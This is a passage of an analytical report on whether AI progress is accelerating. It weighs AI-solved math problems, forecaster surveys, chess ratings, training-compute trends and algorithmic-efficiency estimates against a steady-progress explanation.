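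AI may have saved decades on the Riemann hypothesis. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The only rival was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within about eight hours of its release.

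Counts differ even where nobody disputes the credit. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 372 results for OpenAI's October release, Quanta Magazine gives 377, and Williams gives 706. OpenAI considered about 234 of the 372 (63%) fully solved, and about 156 came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. The count for that one day could therefore range from about 156 to 706, depending on how strict the criteria are.

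The October solutions also differ in kind from most older proofs. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, points out that mathematicians have long treated proofs as a stand-in for human understanding, and a proof that nobody understands is a poor stand-in. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. That will take longer for some results than others. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from 20 November by how "digested" they are. People can read the first, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction. The second, a stronger Navier–Stokes result, has a clear strategy but needs a proper write-up. The third, a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis,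 existed only in Lean.

### The backlog effect

Even if AI's mathematical ability improved by the same amount every month, the number of open problems it solves each month could rise sharply. Mathematicians have already solved most of the easy problems, so few open ones lie far below the level of a good mathematician, and many lie around it or just above. An AI system well below that level solves almost no open problems. Once it gets there, each month's improvement brings many more within reach, and it works through a backlog that built up over decades. After that, only the hardest problems remain, and solutions become rare again.

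As an example, take 100 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds lie between 40 and 60. An AI system starts with an ability of 20, gains 5 points a month and solves every problem up to its own level. In whole numbers:

| Month | Ability | Solved this month | Solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
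| 2 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 45 | 15 | 31 |
| 6 | 50 | 19 | 50 |
| 7 | 55 | 19 | 69 |
| 8 | 60 | 15 | 84 |
| 9 | 65 | 9 | 93 |
| 10 | 70 | 5 | 98 |
| 11 | 75 | 1 | 99 |
| 12 | 80 | 1 | 100 |

The number of solutions per month rises from 1 to 19 and then falls back to 1, with 68 of the 100 arriving in months 5 to 8. In month 6 the record would look like a hockey stick, even though ability rose by exactly 5 points every month.

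Companies can make such a burst sharper by trying many problems at once. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000, and Leech and colleagues estimate that a solution cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average. Earlier models might have solved some of these problems too if anyone had tried. The rate of solutions might also never fall after the peak, because mathematicians keep posing new problems. It would then settle at the rate at which they pose problems that AI can solve.

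The VP ≠ VNP proofs fit the backlog explanation quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic released their models' proofs of the 47-year-old conjecture on the same day, and Aaronson thought their methods looked similar. This would be expected if the best models had just become capable of proving it. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, since OpenAI may already have had a finished proof and released it because Anthropic had released its own.

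In the October release, the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, which gives a rough idea of how much of the backlog is left. If the problems' difficulty followed a bell curve, the model's ability would be about 1.3 standard deviations below the average difficulty, which is between months 3 and 4 in the table. Solutions would then keep coming faster for some time even if the model improved at a constant rate, so a larger burst in 2027 wouldn't be enough to show that improvement was accelerating.

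### Telling a burst from an acceleration

The same record of solved problems can come from steady or accelerating progress. Suppose the 100 problems were instead spread evenly, with one at each level of difficulty from 1 to 100. To solve 1, 2, 7, 16, 31 and then 50 of them, as in the table, ability would have to rise to those same levels. Its monthly gain would grow from 1 point to 19, so ability itself would be accelerating.

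Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know in advance how difficult the problems are. They could sort problems into bands of difficulty before any AI system tries them, and time how long AI takes to get through each band. In the table, the band from 30 to 40 holds 14 problems and the band from 40 to 50 holds 34, but AI takes two months to get through each. If ability had started to rise twice as fast at 40, the second band would have taken one month.

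Surprise is a poor substitute for this test. According to Williams, forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. But steady progress also surprises people who don't know how many problems are about to become solvable.

OpenAI's 4,000 problems come closest to a fixed set, but the release gives a success rate, 9%, for only one date. Measuring a rate of improvement requires results from two dates, and checking whether that rate has changed requires three. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, presumably for a different selection of problems, so the drop doesn't mean that its models got worse. Testing each new model on the same 4,000 problems, with the same computing budget, would supply the missing results.

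Sorting the problems by difficulty would be harder. The October solutions include 90 from an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems included all 500, its model solved 18% of those 500 but only 8% of the rest. Either a problem's prominence is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI, or OpenAI put more effort into the prominent ones.

The problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are another candidate. Erdős died in 1996, so he can't have chosen them with today's AI in mind. He offered cash prizes that roughly reflected how hard he thought a problem was, but most of the problems carry no prize. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the problems and their status. A problem may stay open only because nobody has given it to a capable model, so the test would need a log of failed attempts by successive models as well as the dates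 of solutions.

A real acceleration in mathematics would not show that AI speeds up its own development, although OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggests that pretraining could see a similar wave of advances.

### Paper counts

The number of research papers is an even worse measure, because a paper counts whether or not it solves anything. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. The organisation says in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI.

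Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has an extra day, and the daily average rose only about 1%. The cap also makes later months hard to compare with earlier ones, because a slowdown could now come from the cap rather than from researchers having less to report.

The biggest mathematical results of the autumn first appeared outside arXiv. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on a personal website, and OpenAI and Anthropic put their VP ≠ VNP proofs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI had also put its October solutions there. A count of arXiv papers could leave out all of these results while including every paper with little substance.

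## What researchers and forecasters have said about the pace

People who have spent years in a subfield can try to judge the relative importance of its advances, which a simple count doesn't measure. AI researchers have answered several surveys about whether progress in their own area sped up while they worked in it. In the larger surveys, most said it had.

### Whether their own field sped up

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began informally asking experts he met who had at least 20 years in an AI subfield how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. By 2017, about 15 had answered, typically with 5 to 10%. Of the nine who also commented on the pace, four said progress was getting faster, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*.

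AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) states that only one expert, in the slowest-moving subfield, saw acceleration, but the table below that statement lists four who did. Three of the four answered in 2015 or 2016, so the statement was probably true in 2014 and nobody updated it. All three answers on pace from 2012 were "no change", and both from 2016 were "faster". That would fit the spread of deep learning after 2012, but nine answers are far too few to establish a link.

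In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in their area. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
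| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' careers. But the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives a median of only five years in the area, so a typical respondent in October 2023 was comparing the previous two and a half years with the two and a half before that. That comparison doesn't cover the decades before 2010 or the later change that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

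Researchers may also answer "faster" even when their field is progressing steadily. Recent results are easier to remember, and older ones look obvious in hindsight. Researchers also move into areas that are advancing quickly and leave those that have stalled, and the surveys reached only people who had published at leading venues in the previous year. The question doesn't specify a scale either, so someone who thinks in absolute gains will call even steady exponential growth an acceleration.

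Most respondents in every experience group of the 2016 survey reported acceleration, including those with at least 10 years in their area. This is the best answer to the concern that respondents' careers were too short to judge the pace. Only 38 respondents were in the most experienced group, and they could have misremembered too, but their answers are some evidence that progress sped up in the years before 2016, when deep learning became the dominant approach.

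### Why one method gave both 372 years and 36

Answers to Hanson's question also imply a forecast. If a subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in *T* years, the rest will take *T*/*f* − *T* years at the same rate. An expert who answered "5% in 20 years" in 2012 therefore implied 400 years in all, with 380 remaining, or 372 counted from 2020, which is also the median for Hanson's whole survey.

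Researchers' answers to the 2016 survey implied a median of 36 years from 2020 to human-level performance in their subfields. A researcher with five years' experience would have to report covering about 11% of the distance in that time to imply the same date, which is more than the typical expert Hanson asked reported for 20 years. Much of the gap disappears when AI Impacts sorts the answers by experience.

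| Respondents | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (20 years or more) | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

A real acceleration could produce this pattern. Suppose a field covers 0.5% of the distance to its goal each year until 2012 and 2.5% a year afterwards. In 2016, a veteran who started in 1996 has seen 18% covered in 20 years and, at that average rate, expects the remaining 82% to take 91 more years. A newcomer who started in 2012 has seen only the faster rate and expects it to take 33. Both correctly describe what they saw, and the newcomer's forecast is right if the faster rate lasts.

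But AI Impacts points out that the pattern would look the same if progress had been steady and newcomers overrated it. Hanson also asked about subfields that don't appear in the 2016 survey, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. And some answers are inconsistent with each other. People who named machine learning as a whole implied that it would reach human level in 32 years, while those who named a narrow subfield implied 44, although the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts.

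Grace and colleagues ran the same extrapolation on the 2023 answers and got 19 years. The 2016 answers had implied 40 years from the survey date, so steady progress would have left 33 by 2023. The drop to 19 fits acceleration better than a steady rate, but the two surveys had different respondents, and the later one drew them from more publication venues.

### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Most early forecasts of AI progress turned out to be wrong. In a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) puts the peak of overoptimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent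 machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

Early AI researchers were less uniformly optimistic than they are reputed to have been. A 1970 Life magazine article attributed the most quoted forecast, that a machine would match an average human within "three to eight years", to Marvin Minsky, who denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years.

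Recent forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas earlier ones expected too much. This shift isn't enough to show a hockey stick, because expectations also changed. Muehlhauser found that researchers learned from the failures of the 1960s and guarded against overoptimism afterwards, so the errors could have changed direction without any change in the pace.

The AI Impacts surveys come close to a controlled test of whether forecasters' surprise measures the pace of AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the surveys' forecasts for 32 milestones. The researchers asked in 2016 were too early on six and too late on six. Those asked the same questions in 2022 were too late on all nine milestones that had been reached by the time of grading, and three of the nine had happened before the survey. The 2016 group expected AI to write a good high-school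 history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. The 2022 group expected it in 2025, and ChatGPT appeared three months after their survey closed. The milestone surprised the second group even though it came when the first had expected it, so the surprise can't be a measure of how fast AI was moving.

Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a medium-hard task, whatever year it is. Over the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date moved back by three years.

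Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. It had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. This large change of opinion is hard to read as a measurement of pace, because predicted dates for 32 nearer tasks moved by an average of only one year. The wording of the question also made a larger difference than the year between surveys. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later and about five times the 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023.

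### Who foresaw 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

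The largest misses were in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, the median in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which Todd says apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, came in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

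"Almost everyone" is too strong, though, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people who were recruited mainly through a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Level given at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
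| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters had some help, because the organisers raised several starting levels during the survey after results from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. Even so, the median forecast was close on two benchmarks and too high on a third. The forecasters badly underestimated revenue and cybersecurity skills, but benchmark progress in 2025 was roughly what they expected.

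The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public was more cautious. On a set of hard programming problems, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment under the post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them, which makes the gain look smaller.

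In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast METR's time horizon. The horizon here is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It started at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

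This is weak evidence of a sudden speed-up, because the experts forecast slower growth than the recent trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's trend before 2024. By the time of the forecast, METR's faster trend of one doubling every 3.6 months was about two years old. At that pace, 1.5 hours would become about 7.5 by the end of the year. METR's trends are for tasks completed half the time, so this comparison assumes that the 80% figure grows at a similar rate.

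### Why surprise is not acceleration

Steady progress can surprise a forecaster every year if they assume the wrong growth rate. For example, a quantity might grow tenfold each year while the forecaster, starting each year from the latest figure, expects it to triple.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 3.3 |
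| 3 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 | 3.3 |

The ratio in the last column stays the same because the growth rate is constant. If progress were accelerating, the ratio would rise too. Progress seems to be getting further ahead because the gap grows tenfold every year.

Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his forecasts became more accurate. That suggests the rate of progress rose once and then held steady, although Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

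Some people inside AI companies report being surprised repeatedly. Under *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, Stephanie Chan writes that she is surprised every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". Repeated surprise despite updated predictions is better evidence of acceleration than a single missed forecast, but it could equally mean that people update their predictions too little each time. Only written forecasts with numbers would show which explanation is right.

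### Forecasts of acceleration itself

In a 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress was measured in effective compute, which multiplies growth in computing power by the gain from better methods. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

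Participants also said how various test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, to 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would hardly affect either group's forecasts, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, and the experts, all of whom had some experience forecasting AI trends, were not typical of AI researchers.

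METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate. That is below the pilot's threefold threshold, but it still surprised forecasters who had expected rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues call the part due to AI "very unexpected". In August 2026 the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Their surprise was about the rate of progress, whereas the panel's miss on time horizons was about a level. It isn't independent evidence, because they were reacting to METR's estimate.

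## Long-run records of performance, computing power and efficiency

Scores recorded at the time don't depend on memory or expectations, so they are a better test of whether AI progress accelerated around 2012. Few go back far enough, and the longest record comes from chess.

### Chess

The Elo scale rates players by their results against one another. A player who is *d* points stronger can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so Elo is a logarithmic scale, and exponential progress appears on it as a straight line.

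Programmers developed the first complete chess program around 1957, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that the rise was smooth from the 1960s until the last five years or so. At that pace, each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's best and would be a ten-to-one favorite against the best from eight years earlier.

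AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the later decades with ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. The best rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when it moved about four years ahead of the trend. The association brought in much faster computers at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, so the faster computers probably account for a little over two of the four years. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extends the series to 2023, but it uses the same association's ratings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

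The line doesn't bend around 2012, when deep learning took off, or in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match under standard tournament time limits.

The Elo scale may soon stop being useful for measuring progress in chess programs. TechSpot puts the program Stockfish at about 3,653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* argues that ratings can hardly climb past about 4,000, because a program that almost never loses has few points left to win. Ratings could therefore level off near 4,000 even if the programs keep improving.

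### Sudden jumps

Some people expect a hockey stick because they think technology advances in leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tested that idea on 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives, with the count completed in 2020. It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record that had been rising by 2 a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

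Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts found 88 such jumps, caused by 63 events, and 39 of the jumps exceeded a century. Many were doubtful because the earlier trend was too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and those jumps appeared in 12 of the trends (32%). Another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years (Grace, 2020). Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

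These shares are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. For comparison, the post's author assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%.

Two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concern AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. This is evidence against sudden leaps but much weaker evidence against a hockey stick, because a trend can become steeper without jumping. AI Impacts recorded several changes of this kind. Shortly after the invention of the printing press, book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. The flight speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year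 afterwards.

The number of jumps also depends on which curve people expect growth to follow. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped more than ten years ahead of the expected trend eleven times if that trend is linear or exponential, but never if it is hyperbolic.

### Images and speech

AI Impacts' test can miss a sharp change in the pace of progress, as image recognition shows. In the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at each photograph's label, the winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and about 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The rate fell by 9.4 percentage points that year, against 2.4 the year before, so AlexNet made almost four years of progress in one, or about five on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are well under the test's ten-year threshold, although the pace had risen about four- or fivefold.

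The faster pace also lasted. The winning error rate fell by about 9% in the year to 2011, then by about 39% a year over the next four years, reaching about 3.6% in 2015. This looks like a real bend, but the baseline is weak because it covers only one year of progress in a new contest.

Speech recognition has an older but patchier record, because researchers kept changing the tests. On one widely used set of recorded telephone conversations, Microsoft researchers cut the share of wrong words from 23.6% to 16.1% in 2011 by replacing an older statistical model with a deep neural network. In 2016 the company reached 5.9%, about the same as professional transcribers. The error rate therefore fell by about a third in 2011 and then by about 18% a year, which makes the 2011 drop equal to roughly two years of the later progress.

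### Text prediction and the transformer

The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the best perplexity from LSTM networks fell from about 78 in 2014 to about 48 in late 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer, reached 36 in early 2019, and GPT-3 reached 20.5 in 2020. Perplexity fell by about 14% a year before transformers took over and by almost 30% a year afterwards.

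In 2021 this record came up in a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance in abrupt leaps, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress. Christiano had written that AI applications owed relatively little to key insights. Yudkowsky replied with counterexamples, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and "Transformers as the key to text prediction?"

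Commenters on Christiano's side said that perplexity on the Penn Treebank had fallen at roughly the same rate before and after the first transformers appeared in 2017 and 2018, and that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. They are right that there was no big drop when the transformer arrived. But perplexity fell faster over the next few years, and one of the commenters agreed that this was plausible.

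In translation, by contrast, Christiano read the original 2017 paper as showing that the transformer matched earlier systems with about a hundredth of the training compute from English to German and about a tenth from English to French. A reader who reworked the paper's figures found reductions ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the comparison. Christiano accepted the large gains as evidence against the view that progress is gradual, but expected such gains to shrink as fields attract more money and people.

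Christiano gave the same explanation for AlphaGo, that a large laboratory had entered a field where single programmers had set the records. According to the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is the game's unit of handicap, equal to one extra move at the start. Christiano thought AlphaGo was a few years ahead of what one would have expected.

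The deeper disagreement was about whether perplexity matters. Critics of the trend lines objected that nobody could predict a model's abilities from its perplexity. Nothing in the Penn Treebank curve, for example, indicated that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Their opponents replied that perplexity does track some things people care about. Google researchers had found that a chatbot's answers became more sensible and specific almost linearly as its perplexity fell.

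A smooth average can hide many abilities that each appear suddenly, so a list of surprising new abilities and a smooth perplexity curve could describe the same years. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure overall AI progress, asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. Several studies have since done this, but they need to be read alongside the growth in compute, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 also used far more of it than the LSTMs they beat.

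### Training compute since the 1950s

Training compute has the clearest bend of any long record in AI. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many calculations it took to train each of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Roser's version of the hockey-stick claim rests on the doubling times calculated from these estimates.

| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | Likely range | Growth per year |
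|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022, regular | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015–2022, very large | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months | 2.3 times |

The ranges for the first two periods don't overlap, and the faster rate lasted for at least twelve years. Moving the start of the new period from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes the result. On a logarithmic axis, the two periods form a real hockey stick, with the second straight line almost four times as steep as the first.

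The early trend still rests on only 19 systems in 58 years, or about one every three years, and the list, like Epoch AI's database, leaves out expert systems. The trend in the last row of the table is less certain. It covers very large systems, starting with AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Sevilla and colleagues picked these systems out by intuition before finding a statistical rule that fitted the choice, and they say they aren't confident that the systems form a separate trend.

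Over short periods, growth in training compute could look explosive or stalled, depending on the years chosen. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI analysed 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012. Lyzhov found that it took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that compute for notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, doubling about every 5.9 months. That is almost the same as the rate after 2010. The growth rate changed once, around 2010, and there is no sign of another change up to 2024.

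Before 2010 the doubling time was close to that of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers were getting more compute mainly because computers were improving. At the post-2010 doubling time of 5.7 months, compute grows about 40 million times in twelve years, while Moore's law gives a factor of 64. The remaining factor of roughly 600,000 had to come from other sources, such as larger budgets, more chips running for longer, and a switch to graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks.

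This bend mostly reflects spending and hardware. An idea helped start it, since nobody would have paid for so much compute if neural networks hadn't kept improving with it. But AlexNet's basic design was decades old by 2012, and the curve would look the same whether the money had bought large or small improvements. Spending alone also can't sustain this growth. If compute grew 4.1 times a year and its price stayed the same, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to about $28 billion in four years.

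### How fast methods have improved

If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute, researchers count it as a tenfold gain in efficiency. Grace's 2013 report was an early attempt to measure such gains over long periods, in six areas including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and machine learning. It found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small steps that added up to fairly smooth curves. In chess, each accounted for about half of the progress.

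Later estimates are much higher. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the main ones:

- For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means that efficiency doubled about every 15 months.
- For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is a doubling about every nine months.
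- Whitfill (2025) argued that the language estimate may be about ten times too high, because the models with better methods also tended to be the larger ones.

None of these series begins before 2012, so they can't show whether methods started improving faster that year. Comparing them with Grace's six areas gives only weak evidence that methods did, because the tasks are very different, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give another reason for doubt.

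The researchers began with a small transformer and swapped its modern components for older ones to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the measured improvement with all the changes in place was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains announced in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

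That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared them again. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two trend lines to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage by a factor in the hundreds.

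| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.) The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Until then, developers had been following advice from 2020 to use extra compute mainly to make models larger.

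By this account, two changes produced 88% of the progress. That contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who credit mostly small improvements. It also helps to explain the puzzle in the Penn Treebank record. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, the record should show little jump when the design was new and faster progress in the years when developers scaled it up.

The figure of 352 is fragile, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in either slope into a large one. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, so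 the ranking is more reliable than the number. The total also falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data could explain part of that shortfall, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Patel and Han argued for this explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* in September 2026.

Methods improved far less for someone with a small, fixed amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20 times at the smallest scales, compared with about 32 times from a decade of Moore's law. That is within the range Grace found for the decades before deep learning. Much of the apparent speed-up in ideas may therefore be a second effect of the faster growth in spending, as developers bought enough compute to benefit from a 2017 invention.

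The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as those at every size. Measured "algorithmic progress" can therefore continue exponentially for years after the last new idea, as long as compute keeps growing.

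These estimates stop in 2023, before reasoning models and the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although the models cost much more to run. Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency rose by a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take about three years. If the gain from reasoning models arrived within a few months of September 2024, it should appear as a step or a bend in measures covering those years, such as the ECI and METR's time horizons.

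## Capability measurements since 2019

Progress on both METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI has been roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before, although the exact figure depends on the tasks chosen and how analysts turn the results into a single number.

### How METR measures a time horizon

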